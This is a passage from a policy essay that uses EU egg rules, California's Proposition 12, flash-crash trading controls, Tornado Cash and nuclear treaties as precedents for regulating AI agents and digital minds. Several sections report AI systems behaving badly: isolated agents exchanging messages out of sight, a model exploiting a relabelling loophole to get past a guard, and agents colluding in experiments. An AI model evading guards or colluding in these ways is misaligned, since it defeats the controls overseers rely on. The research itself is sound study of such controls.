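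The long phase-in gave farmers time to wear out their old equipment, but many waited. In January 2008 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and checks that governments follow them, found that producers in most countries had made very little progress, according to a summary on Parltrack. When the ban took effect, the Commission sent warnings to 13 of the 27 governments, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU Commission refers Greece and Italy to court over battery hens violation*. Ten of them, including France, Spain and Poland, still allowed the cages in June 2012 (European Commission, 2012), but by April 2013 only Greece and Italy did.

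Italy had 12 million hens in illegal cages at the end of 2012, according to Compassion in World Farming (2014), a campaign group. The Italian government argued that it had not had enough time to prosecute the farms. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy in May 2014 (ANSA, 2014) and against Greece that September, just over fifteen years after the directive.

Enforcement was late but largely worked. The European Court of Auditors counted the ban among the successes of EU animal welfare policy in 2018. Inspectors could check for cages by sight, and the directive required governments to register each farm and give it a number for tracing its eggs.

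In 2025 about 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU's flock, lived in enriched cages, and nearly all the rest lived without cages. The directive allowed enriched cages, so supermarket pledges and stricter national laws, such as Austria's, probably explain much of the move to cage-free farming. Housing type is also an imperfect measure of how the hens are doing. Hens outside cages can walk and flap their wings, but in large flocks they peck each other, and the directive lets governments permit beak trimming to limit the damage. It left the breeding of hens and the length of their lives to the market.

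### The promise of a wider ban

Under EU rules, a petition with a million signatures from at least seven countries obliges the Commission to consider a proposal. The "End the Cage Age" petition collected almost 1.4 million signatures for a ban on cages for sows, calves, rabbits and other animals as well as hens. In June 2021 the Commission said it intended to propose such a law by the end of 2023.

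The Commission never did, and dropped the plan in September 2023. At the time, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was seeking a second term, and a draft assessment put the increase in farming costs at about 15%. The Financial Times reported this, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Οι πολίτες αποκτούν λόγο και η Κομισιόν υποχρεώσεις* (2026), a Greek report. The petition's organizers sued in March 2024. At a hearing two years later, the Commission argued that its timeline had been indicative and not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*.

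The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission on 25 November 2026. dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission wegen Untätigkeit bei Käfighaltung verurteilt* (2026) explains that as long as the Commission intends to act on a petition, it must publish a timetable and set a new date if it misses one. The victory is rather limited because the court set no deadline for a law, the Commission can appeal, and in theory it could avoid the duty by formally withdrawing its promise.

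The Commission now plans to propose rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by mid-2027. It has given no date for calves, rabbits, ducks, geese or quail. A leaked draft of the poultry proposal would give existing cage farms twelve years to convert, so if it became law in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040, nineteen years after the promise. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks after five years, mainly by having hatcheries identify the sex of chicks before they hatch. The Commission estimates that all this would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of an egg and about 0.5% to its price in shops.

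Nearly two-thirds of the EU's hens are cage-free, while over 90% of sows give birth in cages, according to a campaigner in The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*. The Commission is therefore starting with hens, where the change is cheapest. Bostrom's prediction about competition fits this episode fairly well, since the prospect of higher costs weakened the wider ban before anyone had drafted it.

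### Why a ban has to cover imports

Suppose an egg costs 10 cents to produce in a cage and 12 cents without one (these figures are invented). If a state bans cages on its own farms, its shops can still buy 10-cent eggs from the state next door. Local farms lose business, and farms next door cage more hens to supply the eggs. If the state instead bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, outside farmers who want to sell there also have to spend 12 cents an egg.

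Britain's pig farmers had this problem after 1999, when Britain banned the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows. A weaker EU-wide ban followed only in 2013. The British breeding herd shrank by roughly 40% in the decade after the British ban, and shops sold more imported pork. A strong pound and outbreaks of disease also hurt farmers, so the ban explains only part of the decline. The ban stayed in force throughout, so Bostrom's distinction between losing market share and losing the rule matters here, though the ban did not protect sows kept in stalls abroad.

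In 2008, California voters approved minimum space requirements for animals on farms in the state. In 2010, the legislature applied the hen standard to all eggs sold in California, so that outside farms could not undercut local ones. In 2018, 63% of voters approved Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. It set stricter standards for eggs, pork and veal sold in California, wherever the animals were raised. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their barns had no vote on the measure.

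Many people who voted for these laws presumably still bought the cheapest eggs. They could do both without hypocrisy, because one shopper who pays more changes the lives of very few hens, while a law makes every shopper pay more.

### The Supreme Court and Congress

Pork producers challenged Proposition 12 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, and estimated that compliance would raise the cost of producing a pig by about 9%. They argued that the Constitution forbids a state to control business in other states, and that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed any benefit to Californians. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. California treated its own farmers and outsiders alike, and the majority noted that "virtually all state laws create ripple effects beyond their borders", as quoted in Capital Press' *Trump lawsuit narrows attack on California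 egg rules* (2025). Some of the five justices rejected the second argument because they thought judges had no way to weigh dollars against cruelty, and some because they thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on trade.

But Congress can override state laws on interstate trade, so the producers turned there. A 2023 bill to cancel such laws stalled, and its sponsors revived it in 2025 as the Save Our Bacon Act. The House included it in a farm bill that passed 224 to 200 in April 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*. The Senate's version leaves it out. That version's Republican author, John Boozman, supports doing something about Proposition 12, but he doubted that any Democrat would vote for the override, and the bill needs 60 votes. Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, reported that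 at the end of November Congress had less than three weeks to agree before its Christmas break. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

The producers cite a North Dakota State University study that found price rises of nearly 20% in California for the products covered. Opponents of the override reply that about 27% of producers already comply without major disruption to the market, which doesn't really answer the point about prices. The American Veterinary Medical Association also supports the override, saying the space rules are "not scientifically based", according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). The Animal Welfare Institute found no evidence that the association had consulted its members.

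Some of the law's strongest defenders are now farmers. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who helped found a group that opposes the override, told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for hogs he sells in California. Michigan banned the sale of eggs from caged hens from the end of 2024, and farmers there spent millions of dollars converting their barns. When a judge dismissed a federal lawsuit against that ban in October 2026, the director of the state's poultry association was "very happy", according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026). A similar federal suit against California's egg rules is still going. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* that the judge in that case dismissed it in March, but refused to dismiss it again in October and let California appeal.

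Sympathy for animals led to these laws, but farmers' financial interests now help keep them in place. A farmer who has paid for new barns would lose money if the law were repealed and cheaper eggs returned. Established drug companies have a similar reason to accept the FDA's requirements.

The European directive is a partial exception, because it lasted without a clause on imports. EU farmers competed mainly with farmers in other EU countries, who were under the same ban. Fresh eggs are also bulky and fragile, and imports face tariffs. When the EU let the French island of Mayotte keep barren cages until 2017, it required farmers to mark those eggs and sell them only on the island. Egg powder is harder to control. Shoppers cannot learn from a pasta label how the hens lived, and campaigners say that many egg products come from outside the EU. The leaked draft would therefore set comparable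 standards for imported poultry products.

The work of digital minds would be traded more like egg powder than fresh eggs, because it would cross borders at almost no cost, often inside a finished design or software. A country that required decent treatment for digital minds would need to find out how the minds behind its imports had been treated.

### Poor workers or slaves?

Hanson might say that digital minds would not need this protection. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, almost certainly Hanson (another reader called him Robin), objected to comparing poor ems with slaves. He wrote that most people in history were poor, but a typical poor person did not live like a slave. In an essay that Grace quoted, Hanson asked people who dislike the em world to look at it from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. He thought it might contain far more creatures who consider their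 lives worth living.

But employers would have chosen the residents. If only one person in a million would accept a job, an employer could find her, copy her a million times and truthfully report that the whole workforce agreed, whereas if half of all people would accept it, their agreement is much better evidence that the job is tolerable. Part of the discussion under Grace's post was about which case is more likely. One commenter thought that if large fractions of people were willing to make low-paid copies, employers would need little selection. Another replied that some people would agree to copying with no assurances because they don't care what happens to a copy, in which case the person who consents is not the one who does the work.

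Bostrom and Shulman would require informed consent from any AI able to give it, but they don't think consent is enough, since developers can engineer it. They also advise against making minds that would probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Breeding hens to lay more eggs also weakened their bones, which is a reason to take this advice seriously. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that with digital minds, it may be more feasible to achieve important goals without suffering.

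Safety rules could themselves lead developers to mistreat AIs. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) describes a hypothetical emulation, Emma, whose developer has to test her under safety regulations. The company repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems. A frightened public would probably demand the tests anyway, since the tests protect voters.

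Bradley and Saad also point out that useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount the emulations' interests. This is an argument for legislating early. The EU had to give egg farmers twelve years to phase out cages because the farmers had already bought them.

### Personhood laws and model welfare

American states have so far legislated mostly in the other direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to both AI and nonhuman animals. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying. A Missouri bill from the same year was titled the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

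These measures sensibly aim to stop a company from blaming its software for harm the company caused. Denying AI personhood would still allow welfare laws, since hens are property and have some legal protection. But declaring by statute that AI cannot feel would settle a question nobody can yet answer and remove the main reason for a welfare law.

A few developers have taken voluntary steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let two of its models, one of which had shown what the company called apparent distress in tests, end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to keep the trained files of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Bostrom and Shulman had suggested storing early AIs so that people could compensate them later. In January 2026 Anthropic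 published a description of the character it wants Claude to have, in which it treats Claude's moral status as an open question.

All of these steps are cheap, since storing a file costs little and an abusive user can open a new conversation. None of them limits how many copies a customer runs or how long the copies work, and competition would make those limits expensive. The steps are also pledges, so they do not count as strong regulation. An equivalent of the cage ban would need inspectors who could look inside private computers, where mistreatment is much harder to see than a row of cages.

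Bostrom and Shulman think pigs are more likely than not conscious, but say only that it is "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. Campaigners for digital minds would therefore start with a weaker case than campaigners for pigs. But digital minds might be better at arguing their own case, because they could describe their treatment, hire lawyers if the law allowed it, and write to newspapers in many languages.

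But today's models learned from human writing, so one could produce a moving account of pain without feeling any. Developers can also train a model to deny that it has feelings. A vet can find a hen's broken bone by examining her, but nobody has a comparable test for suffering in software. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, partly because people would start campaigning for its rights. His advice would prevent a serious mistake if AI feels nothing, but if some future system does suffer, training it to deny its feelings would hide the suffering without easing it.

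## Automated trading and software without an owner

An egg farm in the European Union has a registration number, so an inspector who finds an illegal cage knows whom to prosecute. It can be hard to tell who is responsible for software. American share markets have mostly avoided this problem because automated orders reach the exchange through a broker, and regulators gave brokers and exchanges new duties after a crash in 2010. But nobody could switch off Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The American government tried to sanction the program itself, lost in court, and was left with prosecuting the people who wrote it.

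### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. It begins at 2:32 pm, when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

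Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop. Many of the contracts were bought by high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another, and each resale added to volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 80,000, the program sells 7,200, even though there are no new investors to buy them. In the actual crash, volume per minute rose nearly eightfold. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about 27,000 contracts changed hands in one 14-second period, for a net change of only about 200.

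By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Its price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at its exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but they chose the 60% threshold afterwards, and they did not cancel sales at a 55% loss.

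### The dispute over causes

The regulators treated the fund company's sale as the trigger. CME objected that the order was small on a day when traders exchanged 5.7 million E-minis, and that the program sold more than half of its contracts after prices had begun to recover. This weakens the case against the fund company, but the 35,000 contracts it sold while prices were falling were still a lot for a market that was running out of buyers.

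Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. This speeds up price changes only a little in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buyers sooner. In a 2014 version of the paper, they recommended short trading pauses rather than taxes or fees. They also said they could not measure what the fast traders cost everyone else, because the CFTC had ended academic access to the data after their first results appeared. According to a Reuters headline they cite, CME's owner prompted that decision.

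In April 2015 the United States brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, according to Encyclopedia.pub. He had used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to two counts and in 2020 received a year of home detention. But he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied the order book in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They found that the large sale was enough to explain it, given the conditions that afternoon.

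The official explanation of the 36-minute crash has held up fairly well, but regulators took almost five months to produce it. They also took five years to charge Sarao, who had traded through brokers under his own name. This somewhat supports Hammond's prediction that governments fail because they fall behind technically.

### Halts and price bands

In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved its first new rule. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, all exchanges had to pause trading in them at once for five minutes. On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while its rivals carried on, so orders had gone to them instead.

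A single mistaken trade could trigger one of these pauses, so in April 2013 exchanges began replacing them with price bands, which block the mistaken trade itself. A computer works out a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and for most large companies the exchanges refuse any trade more than 5% above or below it. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

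The bands' hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when share prices dropped sharply at the opening. The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Some of the funds sold for far less than the shares they held. Traders would normally buy a fund at such a discount, but they could not value it while the shares were paused. Encyclopedia.pub describes the rules as inadequate on that day. This seems a little harsh, since the bands did rule out penny trades, but pausing hundreds of connected securities separately clearly caused trouble too. Exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

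Halts can fail in other ways too. China introduced a market-wide trading halt on 4 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if a main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. Officials suspended the rule that evening because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the halt locked them in. In New York in June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands let Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares appear to fall 99% and halted trading in about 40 other stocks.

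The SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019, and they were still in force going into 2026. But they apply only during regular trading hours, and exchanges have been planning to trade almost around the clock.

### Broker checks and the audit trail

Before the crash, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, ended this. A broker must automatically check every order before it reaches the exchange and block any that exceeds the customer's credit limit or has an obviously mistaken price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls meet the rule.

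On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, began using new software that its staff had installed on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In 45 minutes Knight sent millions of orders into the market while trying to fill 212 for its customers, and lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the next year, in the first case under its market access rule.

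The rule did not prevent this accident, but it was clear that Knight had to pay for it. The firm nearly failed and soon had to merge with a competitor, which gave other brokers a strong reason to check their own servers.

In July 2012 the SEC ordered the creation of the consolidated audit trail to speed up regulators' investigations. It is a single database that tracks every order from the customer to the broker, between exchanges, and on to a trade or cancellation. The exchanges had to build it, and they dismissed their first contractor after years of delay. Brokers began reporting in 2020. By 2024 the database cost over $200 million a year to run, and critics objected to the government keeping a file on every investor. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, and an appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing the costs. The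 database still existed at the start of 2026, but it had become less useful for identifying traders like Sarao.

### Coffee's argument about fading attention

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, offered a general explanation for this sort of retreat in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Millions of investors each have a little at stake in financial regulation, so few of them organize, while banks and trading firms have enough at stake to employ lobbyists permanently. A crisis briefly makes the public angry enough that politicians can win votes by opposing the industry, so they pass strict laws. Then the public loses interest, but the lobbyists keep working on the details of the rules, the regulators' budgets and the exemptions. Coffee called this pattern a "regulatory sine curve".

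Coffee's opponents thought that laws passed in a panic tend to be bad, and wanted them to expire unless legislators renewed them. Coffee replied that reform is possible only after a crisis, so a law that expires in calm times will probably never return.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed making some algorithmic traders register and keep their source code available for inspection. Trading firms objected, especially to the code inspections, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. Banking offers a clearer example of strict rules being loosened. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, then raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023.

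But most of these rules lasted, whereas a sine curve returns to where it started. Price bands replaced the halts and then became permanent, and the broker checks were still in force 15 years after the SEC adopted them. The European Union tightened its rules in 2018, nearly eight years after the crash. Trading firms there must tell regulators that they use algorithms, record which algorithm was behind each order, and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

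Cost seems to explain which American rules lasted. Price bands are cheap and spare exchanges the embarrassment of cancelling thousands of trades, while the audit trail is expensive and mainly helps regulators. Speed probably mattered too, since the halts were working within weeks, but the audit trail took so long that the public forgot the reason for it before it was finished.

None of these rules was meant to save the jobs of human traders. CME closed most of its futures trading pits in July 2015 because nearly all the business had moved to computers. Regulators protected investors from malfunctioning programs but let programs that worked properly replace the people in the pits. If governments treat AI agents the same way, regulation could be strict and lasting without stopping the fall in wages.

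### Tornado Cash

Anyone can look up the history of a payment on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network. Tornado Cash, which began running there in 2019, hides where the money came from. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 10 ether, into a pool and receives a secret code. Later, the user can withdraw 10 ether to a new address by proving mathematically that they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. If 500 people have deposited 10 ether, an observer knows only that the money came from one of them.

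The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the network that run whenever someone sends them a valid request. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main pools. From then on, nobody, including the developers, could alter them, close them or refuse a customer.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use it. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers, but $7 billion was roughly everything that had ever passed through the pools. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had found at least $1.5 billion of criminal money.

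The companies around the program complied immediately. Its website went offline and GitHub removed the developers' code, but the pools kept running. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the sanctions had an immediate and lasting effect on transaction volume, but that people kept using the program.

Ethereum's design makes it very hard to shut out a program completely. The network adds a batch of transactions, called a block, about every 12 seconds, and a different participant can decide what goes into each one. If four-fifths of participants refuse to handle Tornado Cash, a withdrawal from it waits five blocks on average, or one minute. If 99% refuse, it waits about 20 minutes. Governments would need almost everyone in the world to cooperate to stop the program, as they would to limit the copying of digital minds.

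Six Tornado Cash users, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable pools are not property, because an owner must be able to keep others from using what they own, and nobody could do that with the pools. The court accepted that criminals' use of the program was a real problem, but said it was up to Congress to update the 1977 law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after two years and seven months.

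Prosecuting its developers has achieved more. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. He argued that he could not control what people did with the program. The judges answered that he had helped design it that way and could have built in a way to stop abuse. He appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations, so prosecutors may try him on those again. A third developer, Roman Semenov, has not stood trial.

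Prosecuting the developers could not stop the program, but it warned others against writing one like it. Many programmers consider this unjust, because people who publish useful privacy software might go to prison for what strangers do with it. The warning became less clear two weeks after Storm's conviction, when a senior Justice Department official told an industry audience that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

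### Who answers for an AI agent

Most commercial AI agents are roughly like Knight's trading software, in that a company regulators can identify runs them and pays for the computers. An agent built on a freely published model and renting its own computers with cryptocurrency would be closer to Tornado Cash. It would be easier to stop, though, because a powerful AI model needs expensive chips, and the owner of those chips can shut the agent down. Tornado Cash needs so little computing that thousands of machines around the world run it as part of their normal operation.

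British regulators have decided to rely on existing law for now. The four that oversee competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. Poultney (2026) reported that organizations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators asked companies to meet the legal requirements before launching an agent and to reassess it whenever the product changes.

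On 24 November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that a financial firm and its senior managers are responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A technology company may need authorization if its agent arranges loans or gives financial advice, whatever the company calls itself. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that, in consumer law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats an agent's actions like an employee's.

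Meta's personal agent, Muse, was an early test. Meta amended its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a monitoring arrangement with the data protection regulator, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Meta responded quickly, and it had reason to, since the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. But the monitoring arrangement is voluntary.

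The regulators have been less confident at other times. In April, MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported on a DRCF blog post about how agents blur liability, consent and user control. A law may clearly apply to agents and still be hard to enforce against them, so both views can be right. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October that the FCA was not asking for new powers, though he thought the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move for AI that gives advice.

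It is less clear when the developer of the underlying model should pay. Suppose a shop builds a sales agent on another company's model, and the agent misleads customers. The shop chose the instructions, but only the developer can fix a fault in the model's training. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The European Union will close part of the gap from 9 December 2026, when its countries must apply a new directive that makes producers liable for defective software, including AI. The directive exempts free software published outside any business, so it might well not cover a future equivalent of Tornado Cash.

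American proposals focus on whose interests an agent serves. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a legal duty of loyalty for developers and deployers, because an agent may favour their interests over its user's. Senator Warner's office (2026) has drafted a bill that would require consumer agents with access to email and credit cards to act much like trustees.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage when prevention costs less than paying for it. If an agent makes a million purchases a month and gets one in 10,000 wrong, at an average cost of £50, the errors cost £5,000 a month. A company that has to pay for these errors will spend up to that amount to prevent them. But a company worth £1 billion cannot pay for £50 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed compulsory insurance and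 extra damages in smaller cases that could have ended much worse.

### Identity, logs and halts for agents

A bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what that person has allowed it to do. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to establish this, and to consider whether they should accept payments from agents at all. One method is a digital credential that the agent's provider signs and the bank can check, which might allow the agent to spend £200 on groceries this week. But if a thousand copies of the agent present the same credential, a bank that checks each one separately could pay out £200,000, so the limit has to apply to the customer's account.

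Copying is also a reason to register the people and companies that run agents, either alongside the agents or instead of them. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, while operators can copy, replace or alter an agent. A banned agent could return an hour later under another name. He concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable operators, supported by records of what their agents did and which models they used. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering the agents too.

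The records matter most when several agents are involved. A user's agent may ask a travel agent's software to book a hotel, and that software may pass the card number to a third program that overcharges. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that such chains make it harder to decide who is responsible, and that some respondents to the regulators called for traceable logs. If each company kept its own log, an investigator would face the same problem as the SEC did in 2010. A central log would be faster to search, but people would probably raise the same objections as they did to the audit trail, and more strongly, because it could cover their messages and medical appointments as well as their share trades.

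The FCA also plans to apply its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near-misses. This is cheap and would help regulators learn about problems before they cause a disaster.

Trading halts are harder to apply to AI agents. An exchange can watch prices, and a fall of 10% in five minutes is a clear warning, but nobody has a comparable number for agents that write software, book travel and answer customers. Developers could watch for sudden increases in spending, in messages between agents or in the creation of new agents. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a simple alarm on message traffic might have caught this. But a halt would need to cover all the large developers, or customers would move their work to one that was still running. A halt could also do damage, for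 example by stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records.

### Experiments on rules for groups of agents

Researchers can test some rules on the agents themselves. Abdullah X ran 5,280 short trials in August for *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026). In the main experiment, an AI model plans a task for an organization called Alpha and controls a confidential file. It can give the work to a specialist inside Alpha or to a better-paid option at an outside organization called Beta. The file may not go to Beta without approval or an authorized removal of its sensitive contents.

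The external route always earns 10 points and the approved external route earns 9. The internal route earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, and the lower its score, the less attractive it is to obey the rule by staying inside. Four AI models each ran 96 scenarios under six sets of rules, for a total of 2,304 trials, or 384 for each set of rules. Some sets of rules only instruct the model, while others add a guard, a separate program that can block an action. After a block, the model may try something else.

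| Rules | Violations in 384 trials | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Brief instruction | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed instruction with the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

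Without rules, the violation rate rose from zero to 20.8% when the reward for using the internal route fell from 10 to 2. The guard that checked labels failed because, in some scenarios, relabelling or reformatting a file made its label indicate that the file could leave, although the original restriction still applied. All 22 violations under this guard happened in those scenarios. The model DeepSeek V3.2 was responsible for 18 of them, and nobody had told it to look for a loophole. European egg rules have a similar weakness with egg powder.

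Two methods produced no violations. With the detailed instruction, the models never tried to break the rule. With the better guard, they tried in 51 trials and the guard stopped them each time. In 44 of those trials, they then finished the task properly. The guard therefore relies less on the model's obedience, which matters if future models are less obedient. Zero violations in 384 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks would break the rule thousands of times.

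In a smaller experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, with each request capped at 30 units. When agents that needed less than 30 pursued only their own payoff, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 if the cap was hidden, and seven were if it was visible. When the goal was to maximize everyone's welfare, showing the cap raised the number from two to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced it to zero under both goals. Publishing a limit can make some agents treat it as a target, although the effect was small.

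Other experiments give less reason to trust written instructions. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026), agents ran competing companies that could earn more by colluding to restrict supply. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance and 5.6% of runs with a system that detected violations and penalized them. A written prohibition alone made no reliable difference. Instructions may have worked better for Abdullah X because his models had an easy legal alternative, or because they were choosing a route for one file rather than repeatedly looking for higher profits.

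*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested groups of AI agents with no authority over them. Five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they left each month doubled, up to 100 tons. Together they could take 50 tons a month forever, but taking much more would soon make the stock collapse. Even the best model available then prevented a collapse in fewer than 54% of runs.

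These experiments can help companies and regulators design controls, but they provide little evidence about how states would behave. In the main experiment by Abdullah X, only one model acted in each trial, for at most six steps, and the researcher decided which rules applied. The guard saw every action and was not subject to bribery, budget limits or elections. A state has to decide whether to build such a guard, knowing that its rivals may do without one. The agents also had no owners who could lobby against the guard, as trading firms lobbied against the CFTC when it wanted to inspect their code.

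## Nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals: agreements between rival states

A country that limits a dangerous technology by itself bears the full burden, shares the extra safety with its rivals, and may lose business or power to them. Bostrom's answer was a singleton, or a treaty that truly bound every relevant state. Governments have tried to write such treaties for nuclear weapons and for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The nuclear treaties have helped keep most countries from getting nuclear weapons, but the last limits on the two largest arsenals expired in 2026. The ozone treaty has lasted almost forty years and become stricter.

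### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials expected other countries to catch up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal looked for a way to prevent an arms race. Its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone would work. A plant that enriches uranium can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. The advisers proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Anyone else who opened such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with it.

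Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

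Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The new authority would also have been part of the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to do so in August 1945.

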